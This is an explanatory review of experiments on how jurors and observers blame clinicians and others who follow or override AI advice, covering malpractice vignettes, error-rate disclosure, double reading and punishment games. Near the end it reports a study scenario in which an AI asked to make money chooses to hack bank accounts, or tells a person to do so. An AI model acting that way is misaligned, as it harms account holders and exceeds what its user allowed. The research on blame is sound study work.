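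Whether such a difference matters depends on the limit. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, the tutorial that Tacconelli and colleagues cite for their method, describes the limit as the smallest effect size of interest. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) warns that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the limit is too generous, and that the people concerned often can't agree on where to set it. Both teams fixed their limits before analysing the data, so they could not choose ones that suited the results. But half a standard deviation is very generous here, because in the American replication it is about 0.8 points, nearly twice the entire effect of following the AI.

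The German adults rated the doctor who followed standard advice 0.51 points higher than the one who overrode it (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.76). Tacconelli and colleagues treat this difference as a main finding and did not test it for equivalence. But the limit of half a standard deviation, 0.80 points for these two groups, is so wide that the whole interval falls within it, and the two doctors' ratings would also have counted as equivalent.

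A more useful limit would be the smallest difference that changes verdicts, which nobody has measured. A rough calculation suggests that it could be well below half a standard deviation. If every juror who gave a rating of 3 or less found against the doctor, and ratings formed a bell curve, the 2020 averages would mean that about 18% of jurors found against the doctor who followed nonstandard advice and about 28% against the one who overrode it. Real ratings don't form a bell curve, and jurors may use a different cutoff. Still, a difference of ten percentage points would matter to most defendants, even if the underlying effect is small in statistical terms.

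The confidence intervals are more informative than the word "equivalent". If Price and colleagues are right, following nonstandard advice should look much worse than overriding it. In the American replication, the 90% interval runs from following looking 0.10 points worse to 0.36 points better, so any extra blame for following must be slight. The German adults' interval, from 0.35 points worse to 0.06 better, allows for a little more. For the physicians, Tacconelli and colleagues print two different intervals. The one that matches the means runs from 0.12 points worse to 0.67 better. It barely fits within the limit of about 0.70 and allows for a larger preference for following than any lay sample in the replication showed.

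When the AI's advice is nonstandard, one doctor follows it and the other gives standard care instead. Observers who value following the AI and standard care about equally will rate the two doctors similarly, even if they value both highly, so similar ratings also don't mean that observers ignored the AI. The first doctor's rating minus the second's always equals the effect of following the AI minus the effect of standard care. In 2020, this difference was 0.54 (1.22 minus 0.68). Among German adults it was slightly negative, because they were the only group that gave more weight to standard care than to the AI.

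### How German physicians judged another doctor

Because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts, Tacconelli and colleagues asked the physicians to imagine themselves in that role. They conclude that the physicians, like the two lay samples, followed both the AI and standard care.

The physicians' ratings don't fit the "follow both" model very well. Under that model, the doctor with both kinds of support should get the highest rating, but the physicians rated that doctor at 6.03, almost the same as the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice. The model also predicts a significant interaction between the AI's recommendation and the doctor's response, which the physicians' answers did not show. Brauer and Judd's argument shows that this interaction is the same as the effect of standard care. The physicians' answers are therefore reliable evidence that they cared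 about the AI's advice, but not that they cared whether the patient received standard care. On those grounds, "follow the AI" describes them better.

But the result from 248 people doesn't rule out an effect of standard care. The estimate is 0.22 points, and a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.58. The American adults' effect of 0.29 is well inside that range. Tacconelli and colleagues also compared the physicians with the Americans directly and found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to following and overriding the AI's advice.

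The physicians may also have used a rule that is not among the four models. They gave three of the doctors average ratings between 5.79 and 6.07, and rated only the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice clearly lower, at 5.31. Perhaps they wanted a decision to have some recognised support, from either the AI or ordinary practice. German adults came closer to the opposite rule. They rated the doctor with both kinds of support at 5.24 and the other three between 4.73 and 4.94, as if one kind were hardly better than none. Neither departure from simple addition is statistically significant, so these are ideas for a larger experiment to test.

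Physicians were surprisingly comfortable with the nonstandard dose, even though it was five times the usual amount of a chemotherapy drug and they knew it had harmed the patient. Some may have reasoned that an approved system in routine use at the hospital must have had grounds for recommending it. Others may not have considered the size of the dose, since the statement they rated mentioned only a "nonstandard dosage". A real expert witness would have to explain to a court why anyone would give that much of the drug, and might be less comfortable with it.

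The physicians were also recruited less systematically than the lay participants. The lay samples had a planned size, while the physicians volunteered without pay, out of professional interest, and fewer took part than Tacconelli and colleagues had hoped. Tacconelli (2023), in *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, had already reported the same pattern among 198 of them as among the Americans. Recruiting more people after looking at the results makes a chance finding somewhat more likely. Doctors who volunteer for an unpaid survey about AI may also like AI more than their colleagues do.

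### Lay and expert judges of fault

The clearest difference between physicians and lay people was that physicians were more lenient overall. Averaged over all four versions of the story, the physicians' ratings were 0.67 points higher than the Americans'. German adults were the harshest group, 0.19 points below the Americans. The physicians' lowest average rating for any version was 5.31, which was higher than the German adults' average for any version. The difference in ratings between physicians and lay people was larger than the gain a doctor got from following the AI.

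Pezzo's medical students had also been less harsh than other undergraduates. Loyalty to the profession could explain this, but so could the fact that people who treat patients know how often a reasonable decision turns out badly. The German adults were not lenient, which is evidence against the explanation that Germans in general are more forgiving of doctors than Americans are.

The physicians were also asked to imagine a different role from the lay participants, answering as experts rather than jurors. An expert may feel obliged to consider what colleagues might do, while a juror may feel more sympathy for the patient. Tacconelli and colleagues could have separated the effect of the role from that of the profession by asking some physicians to answer as jurors.

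Lenient judges reduce a doctor's risk whatever the doctor does, so leniency gives the doctor no reason to follow the AI or to override it. Only the judges' sensitivity to AI advice, measured by the difference between the two ratings, gives such a reason. The estimates of this difference are close, at 0.50 points for German physicians and 0.42 for American adults. So far, this gives little support to Stremitzer's suspicion that a different kind of judge would change the result, although this experiment tested medical experts and not the professional judges he had in mind.

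In his 2023 paper, Tacconelli speculates that Germany's comparatively low malpractice pressure would rise if lay jurors replaced medical experts. The harsher ratings from German adults fit that idea and also suggest that German patients may be dissatisfied with decisions that a court's expert would defend. Tacconelli and colleagues propose that doctors take this gap between patients and experts into account when they explain a treatment and ask for consent.

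In a real case, an expert would have the patient's records, not just a short scenario, and would write a reasoned report that the judge and both sides could question. Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that physicians at university hospitals may lack the specialist knowledge and courtroom experience of court-appointed experts. Such an expert would probably know the drug and have a firmer opinion about whether any careful oncologist could have given 4,500 milligrams.

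## Verdict experiments on radiologists who miss what AI found

Neither survey on AI treatment advice included a doctor who worked without AI. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues included one in an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. It was the first of their two studies of the missed brain bleed.

The experiment's 1,334 participants were adults living in the United States. Of these, 652 read about the bleed, and 682 read about a patient who died after a radiologist missed a lung cancer on a CT scan. Xi and Shroff (2025) give the exact question in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" An answer of "no" counted as siding with the patient.

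Each case came in five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on a radiology news site, gives the share of participants who found a breach in each:

| | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| **AI missed it too** | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong** | 34.0% | 56.4% |
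| **AI found it** | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| **AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong** | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding a correct flag increased blame. The share of participants who found a breach was 16.6 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when the radiologist had no AI, and both differences were significant. Bernstein told Brown University that the size of the effect surprised the team.

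Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share of participants who found a breach was 6.3 points lower than without AI for the bleed and 1.7 points lower for the cancer. Chance could easily produce either difference. But with about 130 people per version, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the bleed runs from 18 points lower to 6 points higher.

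This is the opposite of Pezzo's 2006 finding that participants gave doctors credit for following an aid and no extra blame for overriding it. One likely reason is that Pezzo's participants knew the aid was more accurate than doctors, while most of Bernstein's knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The Bernstein participants who learned that the AI's all-clears were almost always right were much more forgiving of the radiologist who agreed with it, at least in the bleed case.

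### Dismissing a flag when nobody has been hurt

Hindsight could explain some of the extra blame, since the patient always came to harm, but an experiment without an injury suggests that hindsight doesn't explain all of it.

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults in 2024 to imagine that their lung cancer screening scan showed a small nodule. The radiologist recommended either another scan in six months or more tests immediately, and in three of the four versions of the scenario an AI system also gave a recommendation. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and chose which recommendation they would follow.

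| | Average agreement | Would do as the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist alone, advised waiting** | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| **Radiologist and AI both advised waiting** | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| **Radiologist advised tests, AI advised waiting** | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| **Radiologist advised waiting, AI advised tests** | 4.01 | 47.9% |

As in the verdict experiment, the radiologist did not benefit from the AI's agreement and was hurt by dismissing its warning. But participants did not mind when the radiologist overrode the AI to do more, a case that Nurek and Kostopoulou's experiment on stomach pain did not include. Patients apparently object to a doctor being less cautious than the computer, rather than to any disagreement between them.

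Even people who generally prefer to avoid medical treatment were no happier with a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did. They objected to one who recommended more, while people who generally want as much care as possible strongly approved of this.

This result may not depend on the AI. In the version where the AI advised tests, participants read that it estimated the risk of cancer at 5% to 15%, while the radiologist estimated 1% to 2%. People might want the tests after hearing the higher figure from a second radiologist too, but Madanay and colleagues did not include that comparison. Bernstein's verdict experiment has the same limitation, and jurors might be just as hard on a radiologist who dismissed a colleague's correct warning.

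### What error rates did to the verdicts

Bernstein and colleagues told some participants how often the AI's findings were wrong. When the AI had found the abnormality, they gave its *false discovery rate*, the share of its positive findings that are wrong, as 50%. When the AI had missed it, they gave its *false omission rate*, the share of its negative findings that are wrong, as 1%.

In the bleed case, disclosing the false discovery rate cut the share of participants finding a breach from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% without AI. Disclosing the false omission rate cut it from 50.0% to 34.0%. In the cancer case the drops were smaller, at 5.6 and 7.1 points, and neither was significant.

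A result that is significant in one case but not in the other doesn't prove that the cases differ. Chance could explain the gap between the drops of 16.0 and 7.1 points in the false omission rate condition. The drops for the false discovery rate, 24.1 and 5.6 points, are further apart, and a rough calculation suggests that chance would seldom produce such a gap.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants saw the two illnesses and their outcomes differently, for example in severity. Participants may also have considered what the radiologist should have done about an uncertain flag. A possible cancer usually calls for another scan, which is a small burden compared with missing the disease. Withholding a clot-breaking drug from someone who may be having a stroke is a more serious step, so participants may have had more sympathy for a radiologist who did not act on a doubtful warning.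 The experiment did not test this explanation.

Bernstein thinks error rates help because people often imagine that AI gets everything right, and learning otherwise makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. He calls that belief "magical thinking about AI" in an American Journal of Managed Care interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). For the radiologist who agreed with the AI, the team's paper suggests that a reminder of one party's fallibility makes jurors more tolerant of errors in general.

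That explanation is less convincing for the false omission rate, because an AI whose all-clears are right 99% of the time doesn't sound very fallible. Participants may instead have reasoned that any bleed such a good system missed must have been hard to see. Jurors who judged auditors seem to have reasoned similarly, since they excused reliance on a mistaken aid only when the aid was highly reliable.

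Bernstein and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by telling participants that, for example, 20% of the AI's all-clears are wrong, instead of 1%. If reminders of fallibility make people lenient, participants should judge a radiologist who agreed with the AI even more leniently at the 20% rate. If they are judging how hard the bleed was to see, they should be harsher, because a miss by a poor system is little evidence that the bleed was hard to see.

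### Which error rate the jury hears

The AI error rates in the experiment are realistic. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a bleed-detecting AI at a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely. The AI missed 16 bleeds, or 14.3% of them, and wrongly flagged 69 scans, or 5.7% of those without a bleed. That works out to about 112 scans with a bleed and 1,210 without, so about 42% of its flags and 1.4% of its all-clears were wrong, close to the 50% and 1% that the mock jurors read.

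A lawyer could describe the same system to a jury in four ways, all of them accurate:

| Description of the AI | Rate in the audit | Side it would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of its flags that are wrong** | 42% | A radiologist who overrode a flag |
| **Share of bleed-free scans that it flags** | 5.7% | The patient of that radiologist |
| **Share of its all-clears that are wrong** | 1.4% | A radiologist who agreed with an all-clear |
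| **Share of bleeds that it misses** | 14.3% | The patient of that radiologist |

Because most patients have no bleed, an AI that wrongly flags only 5.7% of healthy scans still produces nearly as many false flags as true ones. Heard alone, the 5.7% figure makes the AI sound trustworthy and ignoring it sound careless. Bernstein and colleagues tested only the two descriptions that favour the radiologist, and in a trial the patient's lawyer would presumably bring up the others. Mock jurors who heard both versions might be less lenient than those who heard only the favourable one.

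Jurors might also be confused by the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. Brown University's own summary of the experiment describes it as the proportion of the AI's results that were incorrectly negative, which would be a share of all its results.

### Whether a flag that is wrong half the time is an excuse

When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, their blame for the missed bleed fell to about the level without AI. On average, they treated the flag as if it gave the radiologist no information. But if the chance of a bleed was about 8% before the AI read the scan, as in the British audit, a flag that is right half the time raises it to 50%. Some participants may have wrongly thought that an AI with a 50% false discovery rate is no better than a coin toss.

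An even chance of a bleed is a good reason to blame the radiologist, because the patient was about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse, and hardly anyone would want it at those odds. Looking again, asking a colleague, or warning the treating doctor about the AI's conflicting result would have been enough, and none of these required the radiologist to accept that result.

The false discovery rate also doesn't measure how visible this bleed was, but a correct flag is some evidence of that. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* found that AI systems flagged 24 bleeds that one radiologist missed, and that a second radiologist, reading the same scans, found 16 of the 24. This suggests that when AI catches a bleed that a radiologist missed, another radiologist would often have caught it too. A juror could reasonably take that into account, though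 it doesn't prove negligence, since careful radiologists miss different things.

The radiologist can argue that an even chance is the right estimate only for someone who hasn't looked at the scan. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study at several hospitals, found that radiologists detected 98.9% of bleeds and correctly cleared 99.8% of scans without one. The AI detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, which were about 1.1% of the bleeds it found.

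Suppose radiologists with that record look at 1,000 flagged scans, 500 with a bleed and 500 without. They will miss about 6 of the bleeds and correctly dismiss about 499 of the false flags. Only about 1% of the roughly 505 flags they dismiss are real. A radiologist who has looked carefully and seen nothing can therefore be fairly confident that there is no bleed, although that percentage would be higher if false flags tend to fall on hard-to-read scans.

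Radiologists can also often see why the AI was wrong. The British auditors recorded a reason for 64 of its 69 false flags, most commonly patient movement, or a tumour or calcified structure that resembled a bleed. It is also normal for radiologists to discount the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, and only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. If the legal standard is the care that radiologists ordinarily take, it can hardly require them to defer to every flag.

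Both arguments are partly right. The 50% figure is a good reason not to expect the radiologist to accept the flag, but it doesn't justify ignoring the flag. If 8% of patients have a bleed and radiologists miss 1.1% of bleeds, then only about one in a thousand scans they clear without AI will contain one. The chance is about ten times higher after they dismiss a flag. A careful radiologist would spend longer on a flagged scan, and whether this one did matters more than the AI's average record. Participants in the first experiment learned that the radiologist saw no bleed, but not how carefully the radiologist had looked.

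### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The team's second experiment, the study of 282 mock jurors published in Nature Health in March 2026, gave jurors some of this information. In it, the radiologist overrode the flag after either one reading with the flag visible or two readings, the first without AI.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (about 75%) found a breach after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (about 53%) after the double reading. The difference is 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points. Penn State's press release says that jurors were "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the published counts give a figure of about 41%.

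The single-reading result is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, which makes it a useful replication, though by the same team and with the same case. Carey points out in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the double-reading result is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI. Reading the scan first therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for overriding. But this compares groups from two different experiments, and the second did not include a radiologist without AI.

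Some press coverage misreported the experiment. Carey writes that jurors penalized doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but the radiologist rejected that finding in both versions. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reverses the result in its second paragraph but gives the correct figures further down. It also quotes participants' instruction to expect the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists".

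### More effort or an independent opinion

The double reading differed from the single one in two ways. The radiologist looked at the scan twice, and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either could have helped, and the experiment tested only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Read the scan once | Read the scan twice |
|---|---|---|
| **First opinion formed with the flag visible** | 75% found a breach | Not tested |
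| **First opinion formed without AI** | Not tested | 53% found a breach |

If effort is what matters, a radiologist who read the scan twice with the flag visible both times should fare just as well with jurors. They may think that a radiologist who looks twice is careful. They may also infer that a bleed missed in two readings was hard to see.

If an independent opinion reduces blame, jurors should be lenient toward a radiologist who reads the scan once without AI, sees the AI's flag, and leaves the report unchanged without reopening the images. They might see an honest error made before the AI result appeared. But it seems at least as likely that they would see a stubborn doctor who couldn't be bothered to check. An unaided opinion may help only if the radiologist then takes the AI's flag seriously.

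Bernstein and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and their abstract leaves both possibilities open. They conclude there that reading twice, "or at least" giving an interpretation before using the AI, reduces the penalty.

Evidence from elsewhere gives some support to the independent opinion. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked about 600 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, how responsible a hospital was for harm to a patient. They varied how the doctor and an AI system had worked together, using three arrangements described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. In *autonomous* collaboration, the AI does the main task with limited oversight. In *sequential* collaboration, the AI produces a result, which the doctor then reviews or builds on. In *interactive*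 collaboration, the doctor works the AI's input into an independent assessment.

| | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| **AI only** | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| **Autonomous** | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| **Sequential** | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| **Interactive** | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| **Doctor only** | 4.82 | 3.72 |

People held the hospital about as responsible after interactive collaboration as when the doctor had worked alone. After sequential collaboration, where the doctor reviewed the AI's result, they held the hospital nearly as responsible as when no doctor was involved. This difference resembles the one between the double and single readings. The German participants who imagined visits to an eye doctor likewise minded the AI's diagnosis less if the doctor had judged the images first.

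However, a doctor who makes an independent assessment also does more work than one who reviews a computer's answer, so Choi and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate effort from independence either. It also measured blame for the hospital. The arrangement had less effect on whether people would take legal action, where sequential and interactive collaboration differed by only 0.25 points, which could be chance.

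### The price of deferring and of reading twice

Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown and an author of both verdict experiments, warns that results like these give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI. If they disagree and are wrong, the patient's lawyer will use the AI's flag against them. If they defer to the AI to avoid this, patients go through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays for those tests. Bernstein told Bettelheim about a similar risk of "defensive medicine", in which doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves.

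The experiments tested only mock jurors, so they do not show that radiologists defer to AI for fear of lawsuits. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists in one hospital system initially rejected 30% of the AI's findings of blood clots in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason for the drop, but the radiologists may also have learned when the AI was right.

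Double reading would let radiologists disagree with AI at less legal risk, and it might make them more accurate. Bernstein says his group has found that AI mistakes can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion should be harder to mislead. But reading everything twice takes time, and Bernstein leaves each practice to decide whether the protection is worth it.

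Ben Strong, the chief medical officer of the American company Virtual Radiologic, told Carey that an average radiologist faces about one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or one every seven years. At that pace, giving every study a second reading of just one minute would take nearly 240 hours a year, mostly on scans that would never lead to a lawsuit. In the survey of 65 radiologists, a third said that the extra time they spent on false flags outweighed the AI system's benefits.

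A quicker option is to read every scan once without AI and look again only when the AI disagrees. A lawsuit over an override can arise only from a scan where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so the jury would still hear that the radiologist had read the scan independently and then rechecked it. In the British audit, a radiologist who was always right would have disagreed with the AI on about 6% of scans. However, the AI could no longer speed up the first reading.

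Virtual Radiologic uses a version of this system. It runs the AI only after the radiologist has signed the report, because Strong believes that seeing the AI's output first biases the reading. If the report and the AI differ, a second radiologist acts as arbiter and returns the case to the first, who looks again and decides whether to change the report.

A second radiologist should catch some errors that the first would repeat, as the 16 bleeds found by a second reader suggest. But if the first radiologist keeps a wrong report after both an AI and a colleague have questioned it, the record could be more damaging, and jurors may be less forgiving than they were of a radiologist who read the scan twice alone. A check after the report is signed may also come too late for a stroke patient who has already received the drug.

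## Experiments in which observers pay to punish or divide fault between user and machine

A mock juror who finds against a radiologist loses nothing, and no real radiologist is harmed. Economists often measure blame instead by letting people spend their own money to reduce the pay of someone who behaved badly.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used this method to study people who had received advice. They asked 60 people to choose between two ways of dividing 100 points, worth £4, with a carbon-offset charity. The selfish option gave the chooser all 100 points, while the generous one gave the chooser 60 and the charity 40. Some choosers first read advice recommending one of the options, written by another participant or by the language model GPT-4. Others read no advice.

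A representative sample of 633 American adults then judged the choosers. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a chooser, who lost three points for every point spent. If an evaluator spent 10 points on punishing someone who chose selfishly, the chooser's pay fell from 100 points to 70 (£2.80), the evaluator kept 60 points (£2.40), and the charity still got nothing. Each evaluator made ten decisions, one for every combination of choice and advice. Leib and colleagues then picked a tenth of the evaluators at random and carried out one decision from each, so any decision might cost real money.

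These are the average numbers of points that evaluators spent on punishment:

| | Selfish choice | Generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 5.41 | 1.92 |
| **Selfish advice from a person** | 4.35 | 2.24 |
| **Selfish advice from AI** | 4.33 | 2.21 |
| **Generous advice from a person** | 6.21 | 1.71 |
| **Generous advice from AI** | 6.03 | 1.74 |

The article prints 1.17 where this table has 1.71, but its other figures imply that two digits changed places.

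Evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. With both sources of advice combined, they spent 4.34 points when the choice followed selfish advice, about one point less, and 6.12 when it went against generous advice, about 0.7 more. Both differences were highly significant. Earlier experiments that included an unadvised professional had produced conflicting results on whether observers are both more lenient toward people who follow advice and harsher toward those who ignore it. These evaluators showed both patterns, as did the jurors who judged auditors with reliable aids.

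Leib and colleagues' evaluators saw all ten combinations, which makes small differences easier to detect but may also exaggerate them. An evaluator who has just punished one selfish chooser is very likely to notice that the next selfish chooser had been advised to be generous, whereas real jurors see only one defendant.

Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from a person or from AI, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than about half a point. The radiology experiments lacked this comparison, and the result may not carry over to them. Evaluators in this experiment had no reason to think the AI knew better than a person, because they read that the AI worked by predicting the next word and had received the same instructions as the human advisors. Jurors may well expect more of an AI system built to find bleeds.

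### Attribution theory

Leib and colleagues based their predictions on *attribution theory*, which the psychologist Fritz Heider founded and Harold Kelley and Bernard Weiner developed. According to this theory, people explain someone's actions either by the person's character and beliefs or by outside circumstances. The more freely chosen and intentional an action seems, the more responsible they hold the person for it.

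Advice to be selfish is an outside circumstance that partly explains a selfish choice, so the theory predicts a lighter punishment. When someone chooses selfishly despite advice to be generous, the choice seems to come entirely from the person, so the theory predicts a heavier punishment. Evaluators behaved as predicted in both cases.

Based on the theory, Leib and colleagues also expected observers to hold a human advisor more responsible than an AI advisor, because people usually think of a human as having intentions and are less sure that a machine has any. That would leave less responsibility for a person who followed human advice than for one who followed AI advice.

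Leib and colleagues asked evaluators to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the chooser) to 100 (all on the advisor). When someone followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 if a person had written it and 35.7 if AI had. Evaluators therefore held users of AI advice slightly more responsible, but they did not punish them more. When someone ignored generous advice, the average was 16 or 17, whether the advice came from a person or AI.

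Leib and colleagues suggest several explanations for the mismatch between responsibility and punishment, including that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for more punishment, or may have thought about the advisor only when a question mentioned one. The difference in punishment may also simply have been too small to detect. Following human advice rather than ignoring it changed responsibility by 22 points on the 100-point scale and punishment by 1.9 points. At that rate, a two-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points, and Leib and colleagues had planned an experiment large enough to detect a difference of one point.

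Attribution theory explains the results for generous choices less well. It implies that a person who gives to charity after advice to keep the money should look especially generous, but evaluators spent slightly more on punishing this person (about 2.2 points) than on punishing someone who gave without advice (1.9) or after advice to give (1.7). Leib and colleagues had expected advice to make no difference for generous choices.

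The difference is small, but the malpractice experiments do not include this kind of case, in which someone overrides bad advice and does the better thing. Some people may dislike seeing advice ignored, even when it is bad. Or the evaluators who punished generous choices may have thought those choices were wrong, for example because they object to carbon offsets. In that case they would have considered the selfish advice good, and attribution theory would predict what they did.

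### Selfish choices and honest mistakes

The people who chose selfishly knew exactly what the charity would lose, whereas a radiologist who misses a bleed doesn't know it is there and would have wanted to find it. Advice gave the choosers encouragement or permission but no facts, while an AI system's flag gives the radiologist evidence about the scan. Observers may excuse a chooser because someone else talked them into it, and a radiologist because it was reasonable to believe the computer. Little can be inferred about the size of the effects in one situation from their size in the other, and nothing in the charity experiment corresponds to an aid's error rate.

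The experiment is also useful because the advice contained no new facts. Observers who blame a radiologist for overriding a correct flag may reason that the flag made the bleed easier to find. Evaluators could not reason this way about the charity, because the choosers already knew everything relevant, yet they still punished people more for going against good advice. The extra punishment for overriding the Alvarado score in the filmed appendicitis trial fits this, since the score gave the doctor little new information. Some of the anger at an override may therefore have little to do with the information in the advice.

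*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) came closer to studying honest error. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each person then decided whether to let their own answers or a substitute's determine another participant's bonus. For some the substitute was another participant, and for others it was a computer program that made mistakes as often as the participants did. Everyone saw how well the possible substitutes had performed. The people deciding had no bonus of their own at stake, so a bad result was an honest failure.

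Participants could then raise or cut a decider's pay by up to €4, depending on the decision and the result. After a good result, they treated deciders who had used a substitute about the same as those who had relied on their own answers, whether the substitute was a person or a machine. After a bad result, they treated deciders who had delegated to a machine significantly better than those who had delegated to a person. Deciders don't seem to have anticipated this leniency, since those who could delegate to a machine did not make significantly different decisions from those who could delegate to a person.

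Olvera and colleagues found the opposite in auditing, where jurors blamed the auditor more when AI took over part of the audit. One likely reason is that clients and investors expect an auditor to exercise professional judgment, so handing the work to a machine can look like neglect, whereas nobody expects professional judgment from a student solving a logic puzzle. Delegating also differs from taking advice, because a doctor who follows an aid usually has a chance to catch its mistake, and a decider who delegated had no such chance with the substitute's.

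### The moral crumple zone

While Feier and colleagues found that people can escape some blame by using a machine, other researchers worry that people take the blame for what machines do. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

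One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

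In the blame experiments' terms, the operators overrode an automated system that was right. Newspapers reported that human error was the main cause, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading instruments, and the managers had tolerated the filter problems that set off the accident. Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board.

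*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) raises the same worry about medicine, where the clinician at the bedside may become a "liability sink". This clinician is often the easiest person for patients to sue, and the clinician's part in the harm, typically a failure to step in, is the easiest for observers to see.

Accidents like these illustrate the idea but can't test it, because nobody knows how much blame the operators would have received with better instruments. An experiment can vary how much control the human has. Liu and Li (2026) did this in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* with 300 adults aged 18 to 35, who all read about a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, a human reviewer assessed the evidence and AI only searched and organised documents.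 In another, AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. Participants rated the responsibility of the reviewer and of the AI separately, from 1 to 7.

| | AI organised documents | AI made a recommendation | AI did most of the analysis |
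|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer's responsibility** | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| **AI's responsibility** | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

Participants held the reviewer less responsible when the reviewer had less control, which is fair and not what one would expect if observers simply blamed the nearest human. Still, a reviewer who did little more than confirm the AI's work was rated close to the middle of the responsibility scale. Between the first version and the last, the reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points while the AI's rose by 2.77, so responsibility did not just pass from one to the other.

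The versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could step in. Liu and Li acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. A reviewer may have seemed less responsible for accepting a recommendation because the AI made it, or because the reviewer did less of the work. None of the reviewers rejected a recommendation, so the experiment provides no evidence about overriding.

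Liu and Li screened 318 people and kept exactly 100 for each version, but they can't say why they left out the other 18 or whether those 18 had already read a version. They also have no record of the survey platform, the dates, the questionnaire's language or the exact method of random assignment, and no evidence that they registered their plans in advance.

The 18 missing people are too few to have changed the order of the reviewer's three averages, even if all of them had given the ratings most likely to do so. The missing information about random assignment is more serious, because the comparison depends on that assignment. The three groups were similar in age, sex, education and experience with AI, which is somewhat reassuring.

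Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied deliberate wrongdoing. British and American participants read about a person and an AI system who between them stole money from bank accounts, then rated each one's blame from 0 to 100.

| | Person's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Person told the AI to hack the accounts** | 87 | 47 |
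| **Person asked the AI to make money, and it chose to hack the accounts** | 50 | 74 |
| **AI told the person to hack the accounts** | 87 | 57 |

The person in the last row followed an AI system's bad advice and received as much blame as the person in the first row, who gave the order. The AI's instruction was no excuse, because anyone knows that hacking bank accounts is wrong. A doctor who follows a plausible but mistaken recommendation has a much better excuse.

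Blame for the user also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user, who had only asked for money in both versions, fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups being compared at different times, but the drop from 50 to 28 is large.

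### Taking the machine out of the verdict

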